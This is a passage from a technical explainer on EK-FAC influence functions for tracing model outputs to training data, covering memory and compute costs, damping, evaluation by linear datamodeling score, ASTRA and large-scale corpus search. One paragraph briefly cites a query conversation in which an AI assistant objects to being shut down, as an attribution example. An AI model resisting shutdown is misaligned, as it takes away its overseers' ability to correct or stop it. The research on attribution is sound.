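| Stored matrix | Entries | Entries per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Exact block of $G$ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 67 million |
| Input eigenvectors $Q_A$ | 17 million | 0.25 |
| Output eigenvectors $Q_S$ | 268 million | 4 |
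| Eigenvalues $\Lambda$ | 67 million | 1 |
| EK-FAC in total | 352 million | 5.25 |

EK-FAC stores $d_{\text{in}}/d_{\text{out}} + d_{\text{out}}/d_{\text{in}} + 1$ numbers per weight, which is 3 for a square layer and about 101 for a layer with 100 times as many outputs as inputs. Even in a typical transformer layer, EK-FAC takes several times as much memory as the weights.

Inverting the exact block would take on the order of $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, while finding the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ takes on the order of $d_{\text{in}}^3 + d_{\text{out}}^3$, here about $4.5 \times 10^{12}$. Wang and colleagues give the scaling in terms of $D$, the total number of parameters. For a network of fixed depth whose layers all have equal width, the eigendecompositions take time proportional to $D^{3/2}$ and memory proportional to $D$, compared with $D^3$ and $D^2$ for the full matrix.

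The eigendecompositions are computed only once. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe the inversion step as negligible for a large dataset compared with collecting the statistics, which needs forward and backward passes over the data. Each query then needs only the two rotations. For the example layer, these take about $2.7 \times 10^{12}$ multiplications, the same as passing 80 sequences of 512 tokens forward through that layer. LiSSA would need hundreds or thousands of HVPs for each query.

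### Adapting the method to transformers

A transformer applies the same weight matrix to every token in a sequence. With $T$ tokens, the gradient of one sequence is then a sum of outer products,

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t\,a_t^\top,$$

and the derivation above assumed a single one. The curvature depends on how the terms in this sum relate to one another. If they are independent, the average square of the sum along a given direction is $T$ times that of one token. If they are identical, it is $T^2$ times as large. For a sequence of 512 tokens, the two cases differ by a factor of 512.

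Grosse and colleagues expect the correlation between tokens to differ by direction. Directions that correspond to grammatical roles may be nearly independent from one token to the next, whereas those that correspond to a document's topic may be correlated throughout it. Fitting K-FAC to individual tokens and multiplying the result by a constant would work only if the correlation were the same in every direction. They therefore compute $A$ and $S$ as if tokens were independent and find the eigenvectors from these, but in step 3 they use the exact gradient, summed over tokens, so each eigenvalue includes any correlation along its direction.

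They made three other choices for their language models:

- They covered only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and treated the attention weights, embeddings and normalization parameters as fixed. MLP layers hold most of a transformer's parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge there. Grosse and colleagues say this probably misses some patterns of influence.
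- They set each layer's damping to 0.1 times the mean of that layer's eigenvalues.
- For the 52-billion-parameter model, they cut $A$ and $S$ into two diagonal blocks each and set the entries between the blocks to zero. This halves the storage for the factors and their eigenvectors, so the example layer would need about 3.1 numbers per weight instead of 5.25. On a model with 810 million parameters, the split lowered the correlation with full EK-FAC scores only slightly, in a test with five queries.

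Damping proportional to the mean eigenvalue adapts to the scale of each layer's gradients. It is also much smaller than an iterative solver such as LiSSA can handle. Klochkov and Liu used damping of 5 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-1, whose mean eigenvalue they estimated at $5.7 \times 10^{-6}$. Damping set to a tenth of that mean would be about nine million times smaller. By their rule for the number of steps, LiSSA would then need more than five billion steps per query, whereas EK-FAC takes the same time for any damping.

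The damping can still dominate many directions, because a few very large eigenvalues can raise the mean so much that most of the others lie below a tenth of it. The scores of two layers with the same mean eigenvalue can therefore depend on damping to very different degrees.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses no damping in its EK-FAC inverse. It inverts only the eigenvalues above $10^{-4}$ times the largest one in each layer and sets the contribution of all other directions to zero, a step the paper derives from its theory of influence under random training. If the largest eigenvalue is 100, a direction with eigenvalue 0.009 contributes nothing under this cutoff, whereas an inverse with damping of 0.01 multiplies it by about 53. Wang and colleagues found that dropping low-curvature directions lowered the linear datamodeling score (LDS), so the cutoff can affect this score.

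The MLP-only setup is now common. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* fits a separate EK-FAC block to each MLP layer it tracks, using the Kronfluence package with otherwise default settings. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* also uses the EK-FAC eigenvectors to compress training gradients.

### Splitting a score by layer and by token

Since K-FAC and EK-FAC treat layers as unconnected, an influence score is a sum of separate contributions from each layer:

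$$q^\top(\hat G + \lambda I)^{-1} r = \sum_{\ell} q_\ell^\top(\hat G_\ell + \lambda_\ell I)^{-1} r_\ell,$$

where $\hat G$ is the approximation, $q$ is the query gradient and $r$ is the training gradient. Grosse and colleagues used this to see where in the network influence arises. They took the 500 most influential sequences for each of 50 queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, and found that influence was spread almost evenly over the lower, middle and upper layers.

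Individual queries varied much more. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for memorized quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation. One query asked the model to complete "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". When the team counted only the upper or only the lower layers, the top training sequence contained that phrase. When they counted only the middle layers, the top sequence discussed consumer confidence, the trade deficit and personal income, but did not contain the phrase. They re-ranked only the 10,000 sequences that scored highest over all layers, so they could have missed sequences that matter to only one part of the network. The results are still evidence against computing influence only for the last layer, a common shortcut in earlier work.

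The influence splits into separate layer contributions only because the approximation ignores curvature between layers. The inverse of the true $G$ mixes layers, so a training gradient in one layer also affects how far the weights of another layer move. Each layer's share also depends on its damping, because raising $\lambda_\ell$ shrinks only layer $\ell$'s contribution.

The training gradient is also a sum over tokens, so the score splits further into one term for each layer and token. Grosse and colleagues use these terms to show which parts of a long document matter, but they warn against reading them as the influence of the tokens themselves. The input to a layer at one position contains information from all earlier tokens, and the output gradient contains information from later ones. The highlight also falls one token before the token the model is predicting, so when "George" matters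 in "President George Washington", the highlight falls on "President". They could learn little from the sign of a single token's term.

The alternative is to estimate how the score would change without a given token. When the token is a prediction target, the method removes its term from the loss. Two forward passes are enough to compute the effect for all the tokens, one with the trained parameters and one with parameters shifted by a small step along the query's iHVP. The change in each token's log-probability, divided by the step size, is that token's influence. A similar method with two backward passes handles tokens as inputs.

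For the query "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", the simpler method highlighted the word "of" in the top training sequence. The alternative highlighted "water" among the inputs and "hydrogen" among the targets.

### Convolutions, attention and diffusion models

Convolutional and attention layers also reuse weights across the positions of an image or a sequence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe two ways to build the K-FAC factors for these layers. K-FAC-expand treats each position as a separate example and averages $aa^\top$ and $bb^\top$ over positions. K-FAC-reduce sums the inputs $a$ and the output gradients $b$ over positions before taking the outer products. If a layer's single input is 1 at the first of two positions and −1 at the second, the input factor is 1 under K-FAC-expand and 0 under K-FAC-reduce.

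For networks without nonlinearities, the expand version is exact when the loss has a separate term for each position, as in a language model, and the reduce version is exact when the network pools all positions before making a single prediction, as many image classifiers do.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues needed these extensions for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In training, the model receives an image mixed with random noise and predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ depends on which part of this computation counts as the network and which as the loss. If the network's output is the predicted noise, the loss has constant curvature with respect to that output, and $G$ does not depend on the true noise. Earlier attribution methods for diffusion models in effect divided the computation differently,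 which produces the empirical Fisher matrix.

The predicted noise for a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, too many to compute the full table of derivatives. Instead, the team draws an artificial target by adding fresh Gaussian noise to the model's own prediction, then backpropagates the squared error. The average outer product of these gradients is proportional to $G$. The artificial target plays the same role as a label sampled from a language model, and it allows the K-FAC derivation to apply.

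They compared these variants by LDS. Correcting the eigenvalues improved every configuration in which they tried it, and K-FAC-expand did noticeably better than K-FAC-reduce. Using $G$ instead of the empirical Fisher helped only a little. This may be because the K-FAC-expand form of the empirical Fisher differs from $G$ only in the targets and no longer has low rank. They did not measure how close each approximation came to the true matrix, so the link between better curvature and better scores is inferred from the LDS results.

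EK-FAC was less sensitive to damping than the competing methods, which project gradients randomly and use the empirical Fisher. Any sufficiently small value generally worked reasonably well for EK-FAC, whereas the other methods often failed if the damping was too small. Few users could tune the damping, because that would require an LDS benchmark.

The method also had weaknesses. It predicted that removing training images would sometimes raise and sometimes lower the loss on a generated image, but in practice removal mostly raised it. Its predictions of changes in the model's estimated likelihood were more accurate when the training loss replaced the likelihood in the formula, which the theory does not explain. With enough training data, the model was almost equally likely to generate a given image whichever half of the data was removed. Someone who wants to know whether a copyrighted picture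 made an output more likely may therefore find almost no effect.

### What eigenvalue correction cannot repair

The corrected eigenvalues are right for K-FAC's directions, but those directions may be wrong. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. The input is $(2, 1)$ on half of the data and $(2, -1)$ on the rest, and the output gradient equals the input up to a random sign. $A$ and $S$ are then both diagonal, with entries 4 and 1. K-FAC's eigenvalues are 16, 4, 4 and 1, and the measured eigenvalues are the same, so the correction changes nothing.

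But the weight from input 1 to output 2 always has the same gradient as the weight from input 2 to output 1. The curvature is 8 in the direction that raises both weights equally, and 0 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. EK-FAC assigns a curvature of 4 to both directions. With damping of 0.1, its inverse is about twice as large as it should be in the first direction and 41 times too small in the second.

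Hong and colleagues explain that EK-FAC rescales the coordinates but does not rotate them, so it loses any curvature that couples two coordinates. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between tokens can cause the same problem if the pattern of correlation does not line up with the eigenvectors.

EK-FAC also loses the curvature between layers. In the earlier two-weight network, each weight is its own layer, and every entry of $G$ is 1 when the network fits its target. EK-FAC gets both diagonal entries right and sets the other two to zero. With damping of 0.1 and with query and training gradients both equal to $(1,1)$, the true score is 0.95 and the EK-FAC score is 1.82. The overestimate grows with depth. In a chain of ten such weights, the true score would be 0.99 and the EK-FAC score 9.1, because EK-FAC computes each layer's response as if that layer alone had to produce the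 whole change in the output.

It is unclear how serious this is in large networks. Hong and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, at random initialization, the blocks between layers become small relative to the diagonal blocks as the number of output classes grows. This is encouraging for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens, but the proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, before training. Hong and colleagues also cite studies in which dropping the blocks between layers improved training, but, as with the empirical Fisher, better training is weak evidence that the matrix measures curvature well.

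Fitting EK-FAC on more data makes $A$, $S$ and $\Lambda$ more precise, but these errors remain because the approximation converges to a matrix that differs from $G$. Wang and colleagues contrast this bias with LiSSA, which approaches the exact answer as it runs longer. Their method multiplies each LiSSA update by the EK-FAC inverse. If the solver starts from zero with a step size of 1 and the same damping, its first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it using products with $G$.

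## Does a more accurate inverse give better attributions?

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC in 2023 by comparing its scores with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the response that damped Gauss-Newton influence approximates. They trained small networks on two regression datasets (Concrete and Energy) and two image datasets (MNIST and FashionMNIST), and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. For each of ten randomly chosen test examples, they scored 500 training examples with EK-FAC, LiSSA and the plain gradient dot product. They then averaged each method's Pearson correlation with the PBRF over the ten test examples.

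On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated with the PBRF more strongly than the dot product did, and EK-FAC roughly matched LiSSA. The same was true of an 810-million-parameter language model, for which the PBRF could only be approximated with a long optimization run. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA over several queries, even including the time to fit its factors, because LiSSA needs a new solve for each query. EK-FAC and the dot product also ranked the language model's training sequences differently. For the query about measuring inflation, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 sequences contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation", compared with 10 of the dot product's.

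The comparison is good evidence that curvature matters, but weaker evidence that EK-FAC is close to the exact inverse. LiSSA is exact only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Grosse and colleagues ran it for as many steps as there were data points, with the scaling tuned to prevent divergence. If the flattest directions had not converged, EK-FAC and LiSSA could match because they had errors of similar size. Two studies from 2025 instead tested attributions against retrained models, using the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

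### Adding one approximation at a time

Hong and colleagues chose networks small enough that they could compute and invert the exact Hessian. The data were 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and the models were fully connected networks with tanh activations. They varied the length of training (10, 100 or 1,000 epochs), the depth (1, 4 or 8 layers) and the width. For each setting they trained 5,000 models, 50 on each of 100 random halves of the training data.

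They computed influence scores with five matrices, each of which adds one approximation to the matrix before it: the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, $G$ with the blocks between layers set to zero, EK-FAC, and K-FAC. They measured the error of an approximate inverse $\hat H^{-1}$ by multiplying it by the true Hessian and checking how well the product returns a training gradient $v_i$ unchanged:

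$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert H\hat H^{-1}v_i - v_i\rVert^2}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}.$$

Lower error generally went with higher LDS. The Hessian did as well as $G$ or slightly better, followed by block-diagonal $G$, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Bae and colleagues had found that $G$ agreed better than the Hessian with the PBRF, but left open whether $G$ is also better when the target is retraining. $G$ had no such advantage here. The Hessian's lead was proportionally largest after only 10 epochs, when negative curvature should be most common, even though the team inverted any large negative eigenvalues along with the positive ones.

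The table divides the total gap between the Hessian and K-FAC among the four steps. Each cell gives the step's percentage share of the added error, followed by its percentage share of the lost LDS.

| Depth, width, epochs | Hessian to G | G to block-diagonal G | Block-diagonal G to EK-FAC | EK-FAC to K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 16, 10 | 4 / 72 | 7 / 13 | 30 / −2 | 60 / 18 |
| 8, 16, 100 | 3 / 19 | 13 / 26 | 27 / 30 | 58 / 24 |
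| 8, 16, 1,000 | 0 / 5 | 8 / 47 | 51 / 9 | 41 / 39 |
| 4, 16, 100 | 0 / 40 | 9 / 25 | 39 / 12 | 52 / 24 |
| 1, 16, 100 | 0 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 29 / 34 | 65 / 46 |
| 1, 32, 100 | 1 / 12 | 20 / 47 | 9 / 10 | 70 / 31 |
| 1, 64, 100 | 4 / 19 | 22 / 25 | 39 / 21 | 35 / 35 |
| 1, 128, 100 | 9 / 14 | 20 / 43 | 26 / 10 | 45 / 32 |

Most of the error comes from the Kronecker factorization within each layer, which covers the last two steps. K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues alone account for more than half of the total error in five of the eight settings. They cause between 18% and 46% of the LDS loss, although the paper's abstract says they cause most of the loss in attribution quality. Each of the four steps causes the largest LDS loss in at least one setting. In the half-trained network, replacing the Hessian with $G$ accounts for 4% of the error but 72% of the LDS loss.

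The ordering is weakest after 10 epochs, when EK-FAC did slightly better than the block-diagonal matrix it approximates, and after 1,000 epochs, when all five methods had similar LDS. The shares in the 1,000-epoch row are therefore fractions of a small gap. The confidence intervals are also wide for short training runs and deep networks.

Every approximation got worse as layers were added. The fraction of $G$ in the blocks between layers grew strongly, and K-FAC's eigenvectors, which EK-FAC shares, moved further from the true ones. Modern language models have far more than eight layers, but they also have far more output classes, which should shrink the blocks between layers. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

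### Why the error measure can mislead

Error and LDS probably disagree partly because the error measure gives flat directions no extra weight, although they dominate the scores. For the earlier two-parameter Hessian with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, no damping, and gradients of $(1,1)$, the true score is 10.1. An approximation that doubles the flat eigenvalue to 0.2 gives a score of 5.1, while one that halves the steep eigenvalue to 5 gives 10.2.

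| Approximate eigenvalues | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0.1 (exact) | 0 | 10.1 |
| 10 and 0.2 | 0.125 | 5.1 |
| 5 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 10.2 |

The approximation with four times the error gives almost exactly the right score, and the other gives half the right score. Overestimating an eigenvalue can add at most 1 to a direction's relative squared error, but underestimating it can add any amount.

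Hong and colleagues also left out damping, because it would affect the five matrices differently. They inverted only eigenvalues larger than $10^{-4}$ in absolute value, set the rest of the inverse to zero, and did not test other cutoffs. Leaving out damping makes the comparison cleaner but less like normal use. If K-FAC estimates an eigenvalue of 0.001 as 0.00025, the undamped inverse is four times too large. With damping of 0.01, the estimated inverse is 98 and the correct one is 91. Errors in small eigenvalues may therefore matter less in a damped calculation than they did here.

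### ASTRA: using EK-FAC to speed up LiSSA

Wang and colleagues call their combination of EK-FAC and LiSSA ASTRA. It uses the EK-FAC inverse as a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales each update so that all directions converge at similar speeds. With query gradient $v$, the update is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha\,(P + \tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\Big[(\tilde G_k + \lambda I)\,x_k - v\Big],$$

where $P$ is the EK-FAC matrix, $\tilde\lambda$ is its damping, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\tilde G_k$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix on a fresh mini-batch. Removing the preconditioner gives ordinary LiSSA.

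When $x_0 = 0$, the term with $\tilde G_0$ disappears. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\tilde\lambda = \lambda$, the first step then gives the EK-FAC solution, $x_1 = (P+\lambda I)^{-1}v$, so in practice the iteration starts there.

With exact products, the update is zero only when $(G+\lambda I)x = v$, whatever $P$ is, so a poor preconditioner slows convergence but does not change the solution. In the two-parameter example with damping of 0.1, suppose EK-FAC estimates the eigenvalues as 5 and 0.2 instead of 10 and 0.1. It then gives $(0.196, 3.33)$ instead of the correct $(0.099, 5)$. Starting from EK-FAC's answer with a step size of 0.5, each ASTRA step multiplies the error by 0.01 in the steep direction and by 0.67 in the flat one, so the flat component reaches 4.97 after ten steps. LiSSA needed about 250 steps to get that close. LiSSA's speed depends on the ratio between the damped eigenvalues,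 about 50 here, whereas ASTRA's depends on how far EK-FAC's eigenvalues are from the true ones.

### How much ASTRA improves the scores

Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA on two regression tasks, MNIST, two versions of FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 with the convolutional network ResNet-9, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. With the same damping, ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting, and its score was around 0.5 in many of them.

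ASTRA usually converged within 200 steps, while LiSSA was still making slow progress, though each convergence curve follows a single, arbitrarily chosen query. ASTRA was also easier to tune. A step size of 0.01 worked for it on all four tasks in this comparison, while the best value for LiSSA ranged from 0.01 to 1, and LiSSA's LDS depended heavily on the choice. This sensitivity may explain why LiSSA has done worse than a plain dot product in some published benchmarks.

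Ensembling, which averages the scores over models trained with different random seeds, often raised ASTRA's LDS to about 0.6. EK-FAC gained less because averaging removes errors that vary between models, but not those that EK-FAC makes in every model. On the convolutional network, ensembled ASTRA reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. The gap was widest there because EK-FAC makes two further assumptions about convolutional layers, including that the derivatives at different positions in the image are uncorrelated.

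It is less clear how close these solutions were to the exact inverse. For the CIFAR-10 comparison, the paper lists a step size of one hundredth of the damping, or about 0.00014. With that step size halved every 50 steps and the listed momentum of 0.9, 200 steps would close only about a quarter of the gap in a direction where EK-FAC's damped eigenvalue is half the true one. Either the large gain came mostly from directions where EK-FAC underestimated the curvature by a large factor, or the listed values do not match the runs.

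How much computation the solver adds, relative to the search, depends on the size of the training set. On MNIST, 200 steps with batches of 256 process 51,200 images per query, more than eight times the 6,144 in the training set, so the solver takes longer than the search. For GPT-2, 300 steps with batches of 16 process 4,800 sequences, about one pass over the training set. With a corpus of millions of sequences, the same 4,800 would add little to the search for one query.

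### The part of the solution that lies in flat directions

ASTRA probably does better partly because it solves for the flat directions. To test this, Wang and colleagues used the EK-FAC eigenvectors to define five nested subspaces for their MNIST and FashionMNIST networks. The smallest contains the directions with eigenvalues above 0.1, and the largest contains those above 0.00001. As each solver ran, they projected its current solution onto each subspace and computed the LDS from the projection.

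The steep parts of the solution converged first, especially for LiSSA, and the LDS kept rising as the flatter parts converged. At the end, solutions restricted to steep directions had markedly lower LDS than those that included flat ones. This is evidence against both Arnoldi iteration and methods that compress gradients onto their main directions. It also suggests that the cutoff of $10^{-4}$ in the digits experiment may have removed useful directions from all five matrices, although eigenvalues from different networks are not directly comparable.

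The experiment used damping of 0.0001, chosen to make the effect of flat directions visible. At that setting, a direction with eigenvalue 0.0001 counts 500 times as much as one with eigenvalue 0.1. At the damping of 0.0052 that the team used for its main MNIST results, it counts about 20 times as much. Flat directions would still matter there, but dropping them would probably do less harm. The experiment also does not show that low damping is better, because it did not compare the LDS at different damping values.

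### Choosing the damping

The team took its main damping values from the training run, following SOURCE, an attribution method that Bae and coauthors published in 2024. Training for $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ resembles a truncated Neumann series, so it acts like damping of $1/(\eta K)$. The MNIST network trained for 1,920 steps, which SOURCE divides into three segments of 640. Momentum of 0.9 makes the learning rate of 0.03 act like 0.3, so the damping is $1/(0.3 \times 640)$, or 0.0052. For a noisier version of FashionMNIST, trained for only three epochs at a lower learning rate, the damping is 0.10. This rule ties the damping to how far the model could have moved during training, which partly answers the complaint that $\lambda$ is an arbitrary choice. The paper does not test whether the rule gives the best LDS.

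In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the settings of common attribution methods on MNIST, a two-class version of CIFAR-10, and GPT-2. For conjugate gradients, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. They ran at most ten iterations by default, so part of this gain may come from the linear system being easier to solve, not from a better exact solution. The best settings and the best training checkpoint differed between tasks. Later checkpoints sometimes gave a lower LDS, although the theory assumes that training has converged.

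Trying several values of $\lambda$ against the LDS would require retraining hundreds of models. Wang, Deng and colleagues propose a substitute that needs only the trained model. They observed that LDS usually rises with damping, peaks once and then falls, and they prove, under technical assumptions that do not always hold, that it rises at first for most queries. They then derive a condition under which more damping still helps. One side of the condition depends on retrained models. The other side is

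$$\xi = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1 t_3}}, \qquad t_k = \sum_j \frac{\sigma_j\, q_j^2}{(\sigma_j+\lambda)^k},$$

where $\sigma_j$ are the eigenvalues of the empirical Fisher matrix and $q_j$ is the query gradient's component along eigenvector $j$. The ratio $\xi$ always lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 when $\lambda$ is much larger than every eigenvalue, because the damped inverse then treats all directions alike and the scores reduce to gradient dot products. It is lower when the inverse treats the directions that matter to the query very differently.

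The procedure computes $\xi$ for a sample of queries at each candidate value of $\lambda$ and picks the value whose average is closest to 0.5. The constant 0.5 replaces the side of the condition that nobody can compute without retraining. It isn't derived from a theorem, and the team reports that 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well, because $\xi$ changes sharply with $\lambda$ in that range.

Tests of this damping rule covered six settings, from logistic regression on MNIST to a transformer that generates music. The chosen damping gave a much better LDS than no damping, a weak baseline, and was close to the best value in many cases. The rule also worked for TRAK, a related method that projects gradients randomly. Setting $\lambda$ to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues did not work consistently. All the tests used the empirical Fisher matrix, mostly after random projection, so it is unknown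 whether the rule suits EK-FAC.

EK-FAC may need such a rule less. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that almost any sufficiently small damping worked for their diffusion models. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* varied EK-FAC's damping from 0.005 to 0.1 on two-layer networks and measured how well the scores predicted the effect of removing groups of examples. The accuracy of the paper's own method, which accounts for interactions within the group, barely changed. The simpler influence scores varied somewhat more in accuracy, and one variant became noticeably less accurate at high damping on MNIST. This experiment covered only a twentyfold range of damping and used small networks.

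### Errors that a better inverse leaves in place

Even with a more accurate inverse, an LDS of 0.5 or 0.6 is far from 1. Some of the remaining error comes from the randomness of training. On FashionMNIST, ASTRA's advantage grew much larger when Wang and colleagues averaged over several models, which suggests that variation between random seeds had obscured the improvement. No inverse can correct the error from extrapolating linearly to models trained on half of the data. Wang and colleagues also used ASTRA inside SOURCE, which does not assume that training converged. A more accurate inverse improved the scores there too, but they found no evidence that improving another curvature term in the formula helped.

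The evidence comes from small models because computing the LDS requires retraining a model many times. The largest was GPT-2, fine-tuned for three epochs on 4,656 sequences, with influence computed only for its MLP layers. The hyperparameter study used 50 retrained models per experiment, fewer than the 100 that Park and colleagues consider the minimum, so small differences between settings could be noise.

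A higher LDS may also matter little to someone tracing a single output. Each LDS prediction sums the scores of half the training set, so one wildly overestimated example can spoil it, and so can small errors spread over thousands of examples. Someone tracing an output reads only the top of the list, so a higher LDS is weak evidence that the top ten examples are more relevant.

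## How is an EK-FAC search run on models with billions of parameters?

An EK-FAC search first estimates the curvature from gradients on a sample of the training data. It then computes gradients for the queries, and finally for every training sequence that might be influential. With a large corpus, processing these candidate sequences takes almost all of the computing time, and the curvature estimate takes up most of the memory.

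### Counting the passes

This example assumes a model with the shape of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7.6 billion parameters in 28 layers. The curvature is fitted on 100,000 documents, and the search covers 5 million candidate documents of 512 tokens each for about 80 queries. These settings come from *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), which used them to find the pretraining documents behind a model's answers. In the table, a pass means running one sequence forward and then backward through the model to get a gradient.

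| Stage | Paid once per | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the factors $A$ and $S$ | model | 100,000 |
| Compute their eigenvectors | model | none |
| Measure the eigenvalues $\Lambda$ | model | 100,000 |
| Compute each query gradient and its iHVP | query | 80 |
| Compute training gradients and score them | training example, for each batch of queries | 5,000,000 |
| Rank the scores | query | none |

The curvature sample goes through the model twice because EK-FAC measures its eigenvalues along eigenvectors that are known only after the second stage. Fitting splits easily across GPUs. $A$, $S$ and $\Lambda$ are averages, so GPUs can process different documents and combine their totals. Each layer's eigenvectors can be calculated independently, so different GPUs can take different layers.

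Those calculations need little arithmetic. This model has 84 MLP weight matrices, and the larger factor for each has 18,944 rows. Cubing the row count and multiplying by 84 gives about $6 \times 10^{14}$ operations, as many as 25 passes take. Eigenvalue algorithms take several times more operations than the cube, but even several hundred passes would be small next to the 200,000 used for fitting.

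Computing the training gradients accounts for 96% of all passes. Each candidate's gradient can be discarded after scoring, since the ranking uses only one score per query-candidate pair. For 80 queries and 5 million candidates, the scores occupy 1.6 gigabytes.

Five million documents contain about 2.6 billion tokens. Searching a corpus of a trillion tokens would take about 2 billion passes, as many as training on that corpus once. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed of 84 sequences per second for Qwen2.5-7B on four H200 GPUs, with one query and a compressed form of EK-FAC. At that speed, searching the 5 million documents would take 17 hours, and searching the trillion tokens would take about nine months. Searching separately for each of the 80 queries would take 80 times as long.

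### Filtering the candidates by shared words

One remedy is to guess which sequences matter and compute gradients only for those. Grosse and colleagues did this with TF-IDF, a search-engine technique that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. In their variant, a token that appears in $c$ of the corpus's $C$ documents has the weight

$$\log\left(\frac{C - c + 0.5}{c + 0.5} + 1\right).$$

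In a corpus of a million documents, a token found in ten of them has a weight of 11.5, and a token found in half of them has a weight of 0.7. A document's score is the sum of the weights of the query tokens it contains. Each token counts once, no matter how often it appears in the document.

Grosse and colleagues kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for each query. This requires at most 800,000 passes for 80 queries, instead of 5 million, and 10,000 for a single query.

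The filtered search still finds relevant text. For a query conversation in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down, the top filtered sequence for the 52-billion-parameter model was an imaginary argument among the body parts of a chronically ill person. Without filtering, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer learns that its crew must leave.

But Grosse and colleagues warn that the filter significantly biases the results. If two queries have different influential sequences, the difference may come from the model or only from the word matching. The filter also hides cases where the model generalizes between texts that share an idea but few words, which were among the most interesting patterns in their study. Ruis and colleagues did not filter, and they often found the answer to an English factual question in an influential document in another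 language, such as Spanish or Portuguese. A filter based on English tokens could easily discard such documents.

### Sharing each training gradient among many queries

The other remedy is to search the unfiltered corpus for many queries at once. A training gradient does not depend on the query, so the program can compute it once and take its dot product with each query's iHVP. Grosse and colleagues call this query batching.

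All those iHVPs have to fit in memory at once. In the Qwen-shaped model, the MLP layers have 5.7 billion weights, so at 4 bytes per number, one iHVP takes 23 gigabytes and 80 take 1.8 terabytes. Grosse and colleagues say that saving the gradients to disk would not help, because loading them takes longer than recomputing them.

An EK-FAC search can compress the inverse-Hessian-vector products (iHVPs) of its queries. In each layer, the query gradient is a matrix formed by adding one outer product per token, so its rank is at most the number of tokens in the query, often a few dozen. A matrix of rank $k$ is the product of two thin matrices with $k$ columns each. The iHVP loses this low rank because EK-FAC divides each entry of the rotated gradient by a different number. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix of ones has rank 1, but dividing its entries by 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives the rows (1, 1/2) and (1/3,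 1/4), which are not multiples of each other, so the rank becomes 2.

In practice, however, a low-rank matrix is still a good approximation of each layer's iHVP. Grosse and colleagues computed the best rank-32 approximation with a singular value decomposition. On the 52-billion-parameter model, they compared influence scores from the compressed and uncompressed iHVPs for several queries and ranks. They found the scores highly correlated at rank 32 and describe the error as negligible. Influence scores are heavy-tailed, so a few large ones probably dominate the Pearson correlation they used. The result is therefore better evidence that compression preserves the top of the ranking, which is the part people read, than that it preserves the order of the many sequences with small scores.

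At rank 32, an iHVP for the Qwen-shaped model takes up 0.24 gigabytes, and 80 of them take up 19 gigabytes. Scoring also becomes simple. If the iHVP for a layer is $UV^\top$ and the training gradient is $\sum_t b_t a_t^\top$, where $a_t$ is the layer's input and $b_t$ its output gradient at token $t$, the layer's contribution to the score is

$$\sum_{t} (U^\top b_t)\cdot(V^\top a_t).$$

The program never has to build the training gradient as a full matrix. For each token, a query adds about 1% to the layer's forward-pass multiplications. Since a backward pass takes roughly twice the work of a forward pass, 80 queries add a bit more than a quarter to the total, and about 280 would double it. Grosse and colleagues say hundreds of compressed iHVPs fit easily in memory. Ruis and colleagues put their own limit at about 80. They replaced the exact decomposition with a faster randomized one.

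### How much of the corpus is enough?

Even with query batching, searching the whole corpus took too much computation for either team, so both searched a sample. To estimate how large the sample had to be, Grosse and colleagues fitted curves to the 500 highest scores from a scan of 5 million sequences. A power law fitted best for most queries. From the fitted curves, they calculated that for most queries they would have to scan about 5 million unfiltered sequences to find ten that scored at least as high as the top ten found with TF-IDF filtering. They scanned at least 10 million in their other experiments.

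This calculation shows when an unfiltered search matches a filtered one, but not when the search has found the most influential sequences in the corpus. For three queries, the power law had such a heavy tail that its standard deviation was infinite, so searching ten times as much data would raise the typical top score by a factor of at least $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed sequences more influential than any they reported.

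Ruis and colleagues had the same problem with factual questions. The influence of the top documents varied much more between factual questions than between mathematical ones, so whether a sample includes a highly influential document for a given fact depends more on chance. Their main conclusion, that models answer mathematical questions by using general procedures rather than retrieving answers, also depends on the sample. The models might instead rely on documents too rare to appear in the 2.5 billion tokens sampled. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained many of the intermediate answers, and these did not rank as influential.

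### The searches published so far

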